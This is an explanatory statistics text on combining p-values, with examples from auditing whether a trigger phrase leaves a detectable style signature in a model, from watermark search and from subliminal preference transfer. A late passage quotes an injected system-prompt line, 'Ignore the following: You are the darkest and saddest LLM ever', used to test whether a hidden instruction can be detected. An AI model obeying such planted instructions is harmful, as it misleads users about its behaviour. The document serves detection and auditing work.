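Researchers can reasonably divide their tests into separate families if each family answers a separate question and they report every family. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* has one family of five main tests and another of two, and labels a sixth measure exploratory. Kirichenko registered two main comparisons, tested each at 0.025, and reported individual style features only descriptively, without using p-values to select the interesting ones. An auditor who concludes that "this model has a signature" is answering one question, so she should count all her tests together, however many families she divides them into.

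### Searching a long text for a watermark

A watermark is a signature that a developer plants in a model's choice of words. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses a secret key to generate a number for each candidate word fragment, or token, and favours tokens with high numbers. Someone with the key can recalculate the numbers for a finished text and test whether they are higher than expected by chance.

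The test weakens if a person has pasted a short watermarked passage into a long document, because the other tokens add only noise. Testing just the passage would be better, but nobody knows where it begins and ends. A 12,000-token document contains about 72 million intervals, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them would require an extremely small p-value.

TextSeal searches far fewer windows. It uses windows of 64, 128, 256 tokens and so on, and moves each along by half its length at a time. Some window therefore covers at least half of any watermarked passage of at least the minimum length (50 tokens by default). A text of 12,000 tokens has 734 such windows. Neighbouring windows share half their tokens, so their p-values are far from independent, but the union bound still holds.

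To save time, the program ranks all 734 windows by a quick score and calculates proper p-values only for the most promising. It still corrects for 734 tests, because it chose those windows by searching all of them.

The program also tries three strategies: testing the whole text, testing the best single window, and combining up to five separate windows. It keeps the smallest corrected p-value and multiplies it by a further three to account for this choice. When it combines windows, it multiplies the p-value by the number of possible sets of that size, and by another five because it also chose how many windows to combine.

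| Strategy for 12,000 tokens | Number to multiply the p-value by | Uncorrected p-value needed to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 3 | 0.003 |
| Best single window | 3 × 734 = 2,202 | 0.000005 |
| Two windows | 3 × 5 × 269,011 ≈ 4 million | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Five windows | 3 × 5 × 1.75 trillion ≈ 26 trillion | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Sander and colleagues tested the search by inserting 400 watermarked tokens into unwatermarked Wikipedia text. The whole-text test gave p-values above 0.01 once the document was longer than about 4,000 tokens. The search still gave corrected p-values below 0.0001 at 12,000 tokens, where 3.3% of the text carried the watermark. In 8,000-token documents, it also succeeded when they split the 400 tokens into two or three fragments. With five fragments of about 80 tokens each, the evidence in each fragment was too weak to remain significant after the correction.

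Once the search finds that a document contains a watermark, TextSeal drops the correction and marks individual tokens that appear to be watermarked. This locates the watermarked text more precisely, but the limit on false positives applies only to the claim that there is a watermark somewhere in the document. A teacher could rely on that limit to say that a student's essay contains watermarked text, but not to say that a particular sentence is watermarked.

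## Combining all the p-values with Fisher's method

The minimum-p test used only the smallest of the auditor's five p-values, 0.0155 for emoji, which the correction raised to 0.077. Three of the other four were between 0.07 and 0.12. Fisher's method combines all five into a single p-value, so that several moderately small ones count together. *Standard meta-analysis methods are not robust* (2021) recounts that Fisher had agricultural trials in mind, where no single experiment settled a question but several together might. The method is different from Fisher's exact test, which the auditor uses to get the five p-values.

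### From five p-values to one

If the null hypothesis is true and the test statistic is continuous, the p-value is uniformly distributed, meaning it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It is at or below 0.05 in 5% of cases and at or below 0.3 in 30%.

The product of several p-values is not itself a p-value. Two p-values of 0.1 have a product of 0.01, but two independent uniform p-values have a product of 0.01 or less 5.6% of the time, because many other pairs, such as 0.02 and 0.5, also qualify. Fisher's method works out this probability for any number of tests by taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a uniform p-value,

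P(−2 ln p ≥ x) = P(p ≤ e^(−x/2)) = e^(−x/2)

This is the chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. A chi-squared variable is a sum of squares of independent standard normal variables, and its degrees of freedom are the number of squares. Adding m independent values of −2 ln p therefore gives a chi-squared variable with 2m degrees of freedom:

X = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₘ)

The combined p-value is the probability that such a variable is at least as large as X. If q is the product of the p-values and L = −ln q, it equals

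q × (1 + L + L²/2! + … + L^(m − 1)/(m − 1)!)

The auditor's results give the following sum.

| Style feature | One-sided p-value | −2 ln p |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 0.0155 | 8.34 |
| Closing question | 0.078 | 5.11 |
| Numbered list | 0.095 | 4.70 |
| Semicolon | 0.118 | 4.28 |
| Closing summary phrase | 0.642 | 0.89 |
| Total | | 23.32 |

The product of the five p-values is 0.0000086, so L is 11.66, the bracket is about 1,115, and the combined p-value is 0.0096. If the auditor had named Fisher's method in her plan, she would have reported a signature that the minimum-p test missed.

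Each test adds 2 to the sum on average when there is no signature. A p-value below 1/e (about 0.37) adds more than that, so even a result as weak as 0.118 adds to the evidence. The four features other than the emoji have a combined p-value of 0.060, so they supply much of the evidence but would not have been enough alone. Dropping the summary phrase would lower the combined p-value to 0.0042, which is a reason to fix the list of features in advance.

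A single very small p-value can also make the combined result significant. One feature at 0.0001 and four at 0.5 combine to 0.0077, close to what the auditor got from her mix of moderate results. You can't tell these cases apart from the combined p-value alone, so she should always report the separate p-values with it.

### Why the directions must come first

The auditor expected the trigger phrase to make all five features more common, so she used tests that give a small p-value only when a feature is more common with the phrase. If she instead chose each test's direction after seeing the counts, every p-value would be about 0.5 or less. Each would then add at least 1.39 to the sum, whether or not there was a signature. With five independent features and continuous p-values, her false-positive rate at the 0.05 level would be 33%, rising to about 92% with 20 features.

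Two-sided p-values avoid this problem but have less power. Doubling the auditor's p-values (and capping the last at 1) reduces the sum to 16.9 and raises the combined p-value to 0.077. If her only doubt is whether the phrase makes the model more or less chatty overall, she can combine the one-sided p-values for her expected pattern, combine those for the exact reverse, and double the smaller of the two results. That would give 0.019 here. She needs two-sided tests if each feature could separately increase or decrease.

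To test the reverse direction, she has to calculate new p-values from the counts instead of subtracting the old ones from 1. The summary phrase appeared in five trigger answers and five control answers. Its p-value is 0.642 in both directions because each includes the observed result, but subtracting from 1 would give 0.358. Tausk (2022), in *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables*, found this mistake in attempts to detect fraudulent clinical trials by looking for suspiciously similar treatment groups. With 100 patients per group and a characteristic present in 5% of patients, subtracting p-values from 1 gave a false-positive rate of about 38% even at very strict thresholds.

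### When features move together

The chi-squared calculation requires the p-values to be independent. Suppose an auditor unknowingly scores the same feature five times and gets p = 0.1 each time. Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.011, although she has no more evidence than a single test provides.

At the 0.05 level, the sum must reach 18.31. Five identical p-values reach it whenever they are 0.16 or less, so the actual false-positive rate is 16%. The error is proportionally larger at stricter levels.

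| Nominal level | False-positive rate of Fisher's method on five copies | False-positive rate of Bonferroni on five copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 9.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | 5.2% | 0.02% |

An auditor who responds to doubts by requiring p < 0.001 would still get a false positive about one time in 19. The false positive rate also rises with the number of copies. At the 0.05 level, it is 25% with 20 copies and approaches 37% as more are added.

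Real features are seldom exact copies of each other, but weaker correlations also raise the false-positive rate. If every pair of five continuous test statistics has a correlation of 0.3, the false-positive rate at the 0.05 level is roughly 10%.

Style features are correlated for several reasons. Length affects nearly all of them, because a longer answer has more room for a semicolon, an emoji and a list. If the trigger group happens to get more of the long answers, all these features become more common in it, and Fisher's method counts one chance difference several times. Tone links others, since a chatty answer is likely to contain emojis and exclamation marks and to end with a question. Layout links lists, headings and bold type. Some features overlap by definition, such as average word length and a readability score that uses it. Features that tend to exclude each other have the opposite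 effect and make Fisher's method conservative.

One response is to combine only features that seem unrelated. Dima and colleagues did this with three features they call "arguably independent": word count, positive or negative tone, and vocabulary variety. They also warn that measures of vocabulary depend on text length, so word count and vocabulary variety may well be related.

They compared collections of text that mixed the outputs of two OpenAI models in slightly different proportions. With 11,000 texts in each collection, Fisher's method on the three features detected every difference of four percentage points in the mixture and none of three points. A Bonferroni correction over all their features did just as well and didn't require deciding which features were independent. Word count alone did better, detecting 97% of the three-point differences. The false-positive rate is hard to judge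 from these results. Neither method flagged any of the smallest differences, although a well-calibrated test flags about 5% of comparisons even when nothing differs. The collections overlapped, which probably made them look more alike than independent samples would.

### Shuffling whole answers

A joint permutation test accounts for the dependence between features without requiring the auditor to measure it. She arranges the scores for each answer in a table with 40 rows and five columns, then proceeds as follows.

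1. She calculates the five p-values from the real labels and combines them into X, which is 23.32.
2. She shuffles the 20 trigger labels and 20 control labels among the 40 answers. Each answer keeps all five of its scores.
3. She recalculates the five p-values with the shuffled labels and combines them into a new X.
4. She repeats the shuffle B times and counts the number of times, b, that the new X is at least 23.32.
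5. Her p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

If 49 of 9,999 shuffles reached 23.32, for example, her p-value would be 50/10,000, or 0.005. Shuffling never changes how many answers contain a feature, so she can look up each p-value in a short table, which makes the calculation quick.

Shuffling the labels separately for each feature would break the links between an answer's scores and bring back the original error.

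The five identical features also have identical p-values in every shuffle, so X reaches its observed value exactly when their shared p-value is 0.1 or less. That happens in 10% of shuffles, so the permutation p-value is about 0.1 instead of 0.011.

Suppose, in a smaller example, that all three trigger answers contain both an emoji and an exclamation mark, and none of the three control answers contains either. Each feature has p = 1/20, and Fisher's method combines these to 0.017. But there are only 20 ways to choose which three of the six answers are the trigger answers, and one of them gives this result, so the correct p-value is 0.05.

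Statisticians call this approach non-parametric combination. *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging* attributes it mainly to Pesarin and describes a version that also works for lengths and counts. The researcher records each feature's statistic, such as the difference in average length, for every shuffle. Ranking a feature's values across the shuffles gives that feature a p-value for each shuffle, and the researcher then combines the features' p-values within each shuffle.

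The main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that swapping labels leaves the data just as likely if the null hypothesis is true. *Joint Analysis of Cortical Area and Thickness* relies on this to test two brain measurements that the same environmental influences may affect. The auditor's 40 requests are exchangeable because she assigned the phrase at random. If she used paired prompts or repeated answers, she would restrict the shuffles as she would for a single feature.

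Adding 1 to the top and bottom of the fraction matters most when b is 0. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) found that many software packages return b/B, which understates the p-value by about 1/B and can be exactly zero. A p-value of zero would pass any Bonferroni correction, because multiplying it by the number of tests still gives zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that (b + 1)/(B + 1) is exact if the shuffles all produce different divisions of the data and none repeats the original. With 40 answers, repeats are rare enough to ignore.

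The same shuffles can calibrate the minimum-p test through the Westfall-Young procedure. An auditor who runs both tests and reports the smaller p-value has to correct for choosing between them.

### Brown's adjustment

Sometimes an investigator has only the p-values and an estimate of how the features are correlated. Brown's adjustment keeps Fisher's sum but compares it with a different distribution. Correlation leaves the average of X at 2m but changes its variance, as *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* sets out:

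Var(X) = 4m + 2 × (the sum, over all pairs of tests, of the covariance between their values of −2 ln p)

Brown's method treats X as c times a chi-squared variable with f degrees of freedom, and chooses c and f to match this average and variance:

c = Var(X)/4m and f = 8m²/Var(X)

For five copies of one feature, each of the ten pairs has a covariance of 4. The variance is then 20 + 80 = 100, so c is 5 and f is 2. If each p-value is 0.1, X is 23.03, and dividing by 5 gives 4.61. The probability that a chi-squared variable with 2 degrees of freedom is at least 4.61 is 0.1, which is correct.

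If every pair of the auditor's test statistics had a correlation of 0.3, Brown's adjustment would raise her combined p-value from 0.0096 to 0.041. With a correlation of 0.5, the adjusted p-value would be 0.061. So whether she reports a signature could depend on a correlation that she can estimate only roughly from 40 answers.

In simulations, the adjustment works well at the usual 5% threshold. *Zero and Tail Treatment Effect Heterogeneity Test for Semicontinuous Biomarkers* (2025) combined two positively correlated tests, and Brown's version kept the false-positive rate within one percentage point of 5%, while Fisher's exceeded it. But matching the average and variance does not guarantee a good match far out in the tail. *Accurate p-Value Calculation for Generalized Fisher's Combination Tests Under Dependence* (2020) found that a generalized form of Brown's method produced significantly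 too many false positives at the 0.001 level, and that the excess grew at stricter levels. Monitoring thousands of models requires such strict levels. The paper's alternative, which matches the distribution differently, stayed accurate at every level tested.

Brown's original formula also assumes that each pair of test statistics follows a joint normal distribution, which is a crude approximation for yes/no scores from 20 answers per group. The formula uses only pairwise relationships, but *Bonferroni-Holm and permutation tests to compare health data* argues that dependence among many variables can be more complicated, and recommends permutation for this reason.

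Tests that share data can be correlated even if the features are not. *Uncovering Oncogenic Mechanisms of Tumor Suppressor Genes in Breast Cancer Multi-Omics Data* combined several comparisons that all used the same healthy tissue as the control, which inflated Fisher's statistic. The researchers corrected for this with an empirical version of Brown's method, which estimates the covariances from the data. An auditor who tests several trigger phrases against one set of control answers has the same problem. An unusually low emoji count in the control answers makes every phrase look effective, so any two of her comparisons have a correlation of about 0.5 if the groups are equal in size.

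### Exact tests and mid-p values

Fisher's exact test creates an error in the opposite direction. Its p-values can take only certain values, so under the null hypothesis they are not uniform and are too large on average. If the features are independent, the combined test remains valid but is conservative, and it becomes more so as more p-values are combined. In Tausk's simulation with 100 patients per group and a characteristic shared by half of them, a single exact p-value averaged 0.58 instead of 0.5. Combining 20 of them with Fisher's method gave a p-value that averaged about 0.72.

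The loss is large with the auditor's 40 answers. If the features were independent, X would average 7.2 under the null hypothesis, given her feature totals, instead of 10. A nominal 5% test would then have a false-positive rate of about 1%, and the probability of X reaching 23.32 would be roughly 0.001 instead of 0.0096.

Her p-value of 0.0096 contains two errors. The limited set of possible p-values makes it too large, and any positive correlation between the features makes it too small. By a rough calculation, the errors would cancel if every pair of features had a correlation between 0.2 and 0.3. Brown's adjustment corrects only for the correlation, so its 0.041 is probably too large. The joint permutation test corrects for both, because each shuffle keeps the real data's totals and combinations of features.

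Rare features make the conservatism much worse. A feature that never appears has p = 1, which adds nothing to X but still adds 2 degrees of freedom. If the auditor had included five such features, her X would still be 23.32, but with 20 degrees of freedom the combined p-value would be 0.27. The permutation p-value would not change, since these features add nothing to X in any shuffle.

Mid-p values, which count only half the probability of the observed result, reduce the loss. The auditor's five mid-p values give X = 28.0 and a combined p-value of 0.0018. Mid-p values average exactly 0.5 under the null hypothesis, but their distribution is not uniform, so the chi-squared calculation no longer guarantees the false-positive rate. Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson (2015), in *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values*, prove that the calculation becomes conservative when the number of independent tests is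 large enough, provided the mid-p values all have the same distribution. Five features with different totals do not meet those conditions.

They also derive a limit that holds for any number of independent tests. If n is the number of mid-p values and t is Fisher's statistic, the probability of a value of at least t is at most

exp(n − t/2 − n ln(2n/t))

whenever t is 2n or more. For the auditor this gives 0.021, which is worse than the 0.0096 she gets from ordinary p-values. The guarantee is more useful with many tests and rare events. Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues applied it to 58 days of logins on a network of about 18,000 computers at Los Alamos, where a team had staged an attack. They scored each computer by how unusual its new connections were. Most possible connections never happened, so most of the tests gave an ordinary p-value of 1. With ordinary p-values, Fisher's method ranked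 the most active of the four attacking computers joint 8,118th for suspicion. With mid-p values and the new limit, it ranked second. Its combined p-value was still close to 1, so the method was useful there for choosing which computers to investigate first, and would not have supported an accusation.

### Separate runs of the same experiment

Fisher's method is better justified when the p-values come from separate data. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used it this way to study whether a model can pick up a preference from a judge that never mentions it. A small model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge model that had been made to favour one animal scored them. The small model trained only on those scores. A second copy, with the same starting point and prompts, trained under a judge that favoured a different animal. Kim and Choi then measured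 whether the two copies had come to assign different probabilities to each animal's name as an answer to questions about preferences.

They planned 48 versions of the experiment, with different models, animals and kinds of list, and excluded two before applying any judge because the model broke the list rules too often. Each of the remaining 46 had between 8 and 28 pairs of training runs. With 46 one-sided tests at the 0.05 level, chance should produce about 2.3 positives in each direction. They found 22 in the direction of the judge's preference and two in the opposite direction.

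The counts do not show which of the 22 are real, so Kim and Choi required a two-sided p-value below 0.05 and controlled the false discovery rate at 10% with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Eighteen versions passed. Many versions shared models, question templates and random seeds, so Kim and Choi also applied the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which allows for any dependence among the p-values. Ten versions remained.

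Within each version, they used Fisher's method to combine the p-values from the original eight pairs of runs and any pairs they added. The original and added pairs used different random seeds, so it is much more reasonable to assume independence than it is for emojis and exclamation marks. They combined the one-sided p-values in each direction and doubled the smaller result. In one version, where the animals were an otter and a beaver, the one-sided p-values were 3/256 for the original pairs and 1/256 for the added ones. Their product is 0.000046, which gives a combined p-value of 0.0005, or 0.001 after doubling.

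Eleven versions had no added pairs, and for these they entered 1 as the missing p-value. This keeps the rule uniform but penalises these versions so heavily that none could pass. Even if all eight original pairs had favoured the judge's animal, the combined two-sided p-value would have been 0.051. The penalty made no difference here, because none of the eleven had an original p-value below 0.2.

Nineteen versions passed with Fisher's method, including 17 of the 18 that had passed before. One of the two that had not passed before involved a shrew and a cuttlefish. All eight of its original pairs had moved towards the judge's animal, but only five of the 12 added pairs did, and on average the added pairs moved slightly away from it. Fisher's method still gave p = 0.037, whereas a single test on all 20 pairs gave p = 0.108. The original result was strong enough to keep the combined p-value low,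 even though the new runs did not repeat it. An auditor who wants to know whether a signature appears consistently across batches of answers should therefore test the batches together, stratified by batch, and also look at each one separately.

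## Choosing between the smallest p-value and Fisher's method

The auditor's five p-values gave a combined p-value of 0.077 with the minimum-p test and 0.0096 with Fisher's method, so her conclusion depended on which test she had planned to use. The results differ because the two tests are good at detecting different kinds of signature.

Suppose a researcher tests five independent features and every p-value is 0.06. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest by five, which gives 0.30, while Fisher's method gives 0.0017. Now suppose one p-value is 0.002 and the other four are 0.5. Bonferroni gives 0.010 and Fisher's method gives 0.055. At the 0.05 level, Fisher's method detects a signature only in the first case, and Bonferroni only in the second.

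A signal is sparse if the signature shows strongly in one or a few features, and dense if it shows weakly in many. The first set of p-values looks like a dense signal and the second like a sparse one.

### Power against sparse and dense signals

Suppose an auditor scores 20 independent features, and each test statistic is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The mean is 0 if the trigger phrase has no effect on the feature and higher if the phrase makes the feature more common. With 100 answers in each group, the mean is about 1 if the feature's frequency rises from 10% to 15%, about 2 if it rises to 20%, and about 4 if it rises to 32%.

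The minimum-p test looks for a single p-value of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 or less, which requires a statistic of at least 2.81. Stouffer's method adds up all 20 statistics and divides by √20. If the phrase raises k features to a mean of d, the power of each test at the one-sided 0.05 level is

minimum-p: 1 − Φ(2.81 − d)^k × 0.9975^(20 − k)

Stouffer: Φ(kd/√20 − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Fisher's method has no such simple formula, so its column in the table comes from a numerical approximation.

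| Features affected (of 20) | Mean of each | Minimum-p | Stouffer | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.998 | 0.99 |

Stouffer's method does badly in the first row because the sum of 20 statistics has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a shift of 4 in one feature is hard to distinguish from random variation. In the last row, the small shifts add up to 20, which is far larger than the random variation. The minimum-p test detects this signature only half the time because it uses only one feature.

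Adding useless features weakens both tests, but it weakens a sum-based test such as Stouffer's method proportionally more. If the auditor scores 100 features instead of 20 and the phrase still affects only one, the power of the minimum-p test falls from 0.89 to 0.77 and that of Stouffer's method from 0.23 to 0.11.

A sum's advantage against dense signals also depends heavily on the features being independent. If every pair of the 20 statistics has a correlation of 0.3, the power of Stouffer's method in the last row drops from 0.998 to 0.53, even after the auditor corrects its threshold for the correlation. Without that correction, Stouffer's method would give a false positive 26% of the time. The power of the minimum-p test falls to 0.36. Twenty style features that all reflect how chatty an answer is provide much less evidence than 20 independent features would.

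### How Fisher's method differs from Stouffer's

An auditor who has only p-values can still use Stouffer's method. She converts each p-value into the z-score that a standard normal variable exceeds with that probability, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.06 becomes 1.55 and 0.002 becomes 2.88. She then adds the z-scores and divides the sum by the square root of how many there are.

Fisher's method gives much more weight to very small p-values than Stouffer's method does. Suppose two features have p-values of 0.0001 and 0.9999. Their normal scores cancel exactly, so Stouffer's method gives 0.5. Fisher's method gives 0.001, because the large p-value adds almost nothing to the sum and cannot reduce it. Stouffer's method is reasonable if a strong result in the wrong direction should count against the signature, as it might if the auditor predicted a generally chattier style. Fisher's method suits her better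 if one strongly affected feature would be enough evidence of the signature.

Stouffer's method usually gives a smaller combined p-value than Fisher's when the individual p-values are similar. The *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007) quotes this rule of thumb from the psychologists Darlington and Hayes. For five p-values of 0.06, Stouffer's method gives 0.0003 and Fisher's gives 0.0017. For one p-value of 0.002 and four of 0.5, Fisher's method gives the smaller result, 0.055 compared with 0.099. On the auditor's data, Stouffer's method gives 0.005 and Fisher's gives 0.0096.

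### Why no combination is always best

Birnbaum proved in 1954 that any method of combining independent p-values is the best possible one against some alternative, provided that a smaller p-value never weakens the overall evidence. The minimum-p test, Fisher's method and Stouffer's method all meet this condition, so none of them can be best against every signature. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017) start from this result in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* and work out which alternative suits each method.

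Stouffer's method is most powerful when the test statistics are normal and the signature shifts all of them by the same amount. Fisher's method is most powerful when the p-values are concentrated near zero, with a density proportional to p^(a − 1) for some a between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5, for example, 22% of the p-values are at or below 0.05 and 10% are at or below 0.01.

Heard and Rubin-Delanchy find the minimum-p test optimal only in an artificial case, where one p-value is surprisingly small and the others are spread evenly between that value and 1. Their conclusion that the test is very hard to justify in practice seems too harsh. A test can work well without being exactly optimal, as the first row of the power table shows, and their simulations gave every test being combined the same real effect, making the signal as dense as possible. *TFisher Tests* (2018) describes Fisher's method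 as optimal for very dense signals and the minimum-p test as optimal for very sparse ones. Between these extremes, it recommends combining only the smaller p-values.

Fisher's method is optimal in a specific sense, though statisticians sometimes leave out the qualification. Fang, Chang and Tseng (2022) explain in *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* that its combined p-value shrinks at the fastest possible rate as the amount of data behind each test grows. The minimum-p test and Stouffer's method do not have this property. The result applies in the limit of ever more data with a fixed number of tests, so it provides little guidance for five features and 20 answers per group.

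Fang and colleagues also simulated between 10 and 80 tests, with signals in 10% to 70% of them. Fisher's method had the most power when more than half of the tests carried a signal. When fewer than 30% did, it had clearly less power than versions that focus on the smaller p-values. Methods designed for sparse signals, including the minimum-p test, did best only when signals were very rare, such as one in ten tests.

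One of those versions, the adaptive Fisher method, starts with the smallest p-value alone, then combines the two smallest, and so on. On the auditor's data, the results are 0.0155, 0.0093, 0.0059, 0.0042 and 0.0096. The method keeps the smallest, 0.0042, which combines four features and leaves out the closing summary phrase. This number is too small to use as a p-value because it was picked as the smallest of five. The auditor has to shuffle the trigger and control labels repeatedly, run the same search after each shuffle, and compare 0.0042 with the smallest result from each. With this correction, it is legitimate to drop an unhelpful feature after seeing the data.

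### A comparison on two older OpenAI models

Dima and colleagues compared these approaches on real model outputs. They asked each of five OpenAI models for fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and collected 22,000 texts per model. They scored each text on 11 features:

- word count, words of more than six letters, and common verbs
- two measures of vocabulary variety and one of reading ease
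- two measures of positive or negative feeling
- three dictionary scores intended to capture analytical thinking, social status and authenticity.

For each feature, they used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the distribution of scores in two collections.

To find the smallest detectable change, they mixed texts from text-davinci-003 with texts from its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. They replaced a fixed percentage of the older model's texts at each step and compared each collection with the next. The table gives the percentage of these pairs that each test told apart when the collections contained 22,000 texts.

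| Test | 10% difference | 5% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 0 |
| Positive or negative feeling (VADER score) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Vocabulary variety (MTLD) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common verbs | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading ease | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonferroni over all features | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
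| Fisher's method over the first three | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Word count alone did better than either combination. It needed only a p-value below 0.05, whereas a Bonferroni correction for 11 features requires 0.0045 or less. If the other two features had contributed nothing to Fisher's sum, word count would have needed a p-value of about 0.0018. Testing only word count would have helped an auditor who knew to choose it, but without that knowledge she could just as easily have chosen reading ease and found nothing.

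The tie between Bonferroni and Fisher's method is weak evidence that they are equally good, because Fisher's method used three of the better features, while Bonferroni used all 11, including several that detected almost nothing. The experiment also included only a few sizes of difference, so the two tests could give the same result at 2% and 3% but differ in between.

A larger problem is that the compared collections share most of their texts. Dima and colleagues say so in the caption to their sampling diagram, and their results confirm it. They measured perplexity, or how poorly another model, GPT-2, predicts a text. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the two models' perplexity scores was 0.365, so replacing 1% of the texts should move the distribution by about 0.0037. The measured distances for differences of 1% were 0.003 and 0.004.

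Two independent collections of 22,000 texts would typically be about 0.008 apart even if the same model wrote both. The reported p-values for the 1% differences were 1.000 and 0.995. With independent collections, a p-value of 0.995 or more would occur at most about once in 200 comparisons.

Sharing texts removes most of the random variation that the test allows for, which is why the detection rates jump from 0 to nearly 100. At this sample size, a distance of about 0.013 gives p = 0.05. The two models' word counts are apparently about 0.67 apart, so a 2% difference produces a distance just above 0.013 almost every time, and a 1% difference never reaches it. A user who collects fresh answers each week would see the rates rise much more gradually, and would sometimes miss a 3% difference or get an alarm for a 1% difference.

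All three features in Fisher's method may also depend on text length, including the VADER score, which adds up the weights of emotional words and so can grow as a review gets longer. If the newer model differs mainly in writing longer texts, Fisher's method may count that one change three times.

Dima and colleagues do not give a false-positive rate for either combined test. They did compare texts from the same model, but only one feature at a time. Perplexity gave p-values between 0.23 and 0.90 for the five models, and they ran 55 such comparisons on the other features. To measure the false-positive rate of the combined tests, they would need to run them on many pairs of separate collections of texts from one unchanged model. The table only shows how often the tests react to a change.

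In a separate experiment, they tested for a hidden instruction using a single feature chosen for the purpose, the VADER sentiment score. They had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews with its normal system prompt, and 3,000 more after adding "Ignore the following: You are the darkest and saddest LLM ever." The average score fell from 0.584 to 0.420, with a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻²⁶. When they replaced "darkest and saddest" with "brightest and happiest", the average also fell, to 0.480, so a one-sided test for happier reviews would have missed the change.

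### Higher criticism

Higher criticism looks for an excess of small p-values. If the third smallest of 20 p-values is 0.01, then 15% of them are at or below 0.01, where chance would give 1%. The method calculates a standardised version of this excess for each small p-value and keeps the largest. In the version that Kashtan and Kipnis (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, use, the score for the j-th smallest of n p-values is

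√n × (j/n − p₍ⱼ₎) / √(j/n × (1 − j/n))

One study tested whether a person had edited a few sentences of an article that a language model had written. It measured how well GPT-2 predicted each sentence, then computed a p-value for each by comparing the result with sentences of the same length that the suspected model had written. It combined the p-values with higher criticism because an editor might change only a few scattered sentences. The study recommends Fisher's method for heavily edited articles, where many sentences would each show a faint trace.

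Higher criticism also produces a list of suspicious sentences, those with p-values at or below the one that gave the largest score. The list can contain mistakes. In Kashtan and Kipnis's example, an article about Welsh corgis, it wrongly included the opening sentence, which ChatGPT had written. They suggest the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for anyone who needs to limit the share of such mistakes.

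Higher criticism is of little use to an auditor with a short list of features. Kashtan and Kipnis consider only the smallest quarter of the p-values. With five features, that leaves one, so the method becomes the minimum-p test. It is more useful with hundreds of features, if the auditor expects the signature to affect perhaps five or ten of them.

The auditor would also have to find the threshold by simulation. Kashtan and Kipnis recommend using whole documents from the unaltered model where possible, because neighbouring sentences are related. In her experiment, the auditor could shuffle the labels of whole answers, which would also keep neighbouring sentences together.

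### The Cauchy combination and the harmonic mean

The Cauchy combination test avoids the need for shuffling. Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, convert each p-value into tan((0.5 − p)π) and take the average, T. The combined p-value is

0.5 − arctan(T)/π

If a p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, its converted value follows the Cauchy distribution, which produces extremely large values far more often than the normal distribution does. The average of several Cauchy variables has the same distribution as a single one if they are all independent or all identical, so the formula is exact for independent features and for perfect duplicates. Liu and Xie prove that it is also approximately right for very small p-values under other correlations, provided each pair of test statistics follows a joint normal distribution.

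The drawback of this robustness is that the combined p-value never falls below the smallest individual one, even when all the p-values agree. Five p-values of 0.06 give a combined p-value of 0.06, whether they come from five independent features or from one feature scored five times. One p-value of 0.002 and four of 0.5 give 0.010, the same as Bonferroni. The auditor's five p-values give 0.053, just above the threshold.

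The few smallest p-values dominate the average in the Cauchy test, so it behaves like a slightly less strict minimum-p test. Long, Li and colleagues (2021) show in *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* that, under certain conditions, the Cauchy test has at least as much power as the minimum-p test when the number of p-values is very large. Liu and Xie simulated 20 to 60 tests, with signals in 5% to 20% of them, and found that the Cauchy test did better than the minimum-p test when the signals were not very sparse. Higher criticism lost much of its power as the correlation increased, while the Cauchy test kept most of its power.

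Its main advantage is speed. Liu and Xie used it to test 15,279 genes for a link to Crohn's disease in about 10 seconds, combining the p-values of the genetic variants within each gene. The minimum-p test, higher criticism and a related method took nearly 12 days, because they needed shuffling to account for correlations between the variants. The speed would matter to someone monitoring thousands of models, but an auditor with 40 answers can run 9,999 shuffles quickly.

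The Cauchy method can fail with exact tests because a feature that never appears has a p-value of 1. This converts to minus infinity and makes the combined p-value 1, however strong the other results are. Fang and colleagues suggest treating every p-value above 0.99 as 0.99. Even then, adding one such feature to the auditor's five would raise her combined p-value from 0.053 to 0.60. She should remove features that never appear before using this method, which is safe if she looks only at the totals to identify them.

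The harmonic mean p-value is the number of p-values divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For the auditor's data, it is 5/98.06 = 0.051. It is usually close to the Cauchy result because small p-values have large reciprocals, but a p-value of 1 raises it much less. Adding a feature that never appears would raise the harmonic mean only to 0.061. The harmonic mean is slightly too small to serve as a p-value without a correction, so the auditor's 0.051 would not count as significant.

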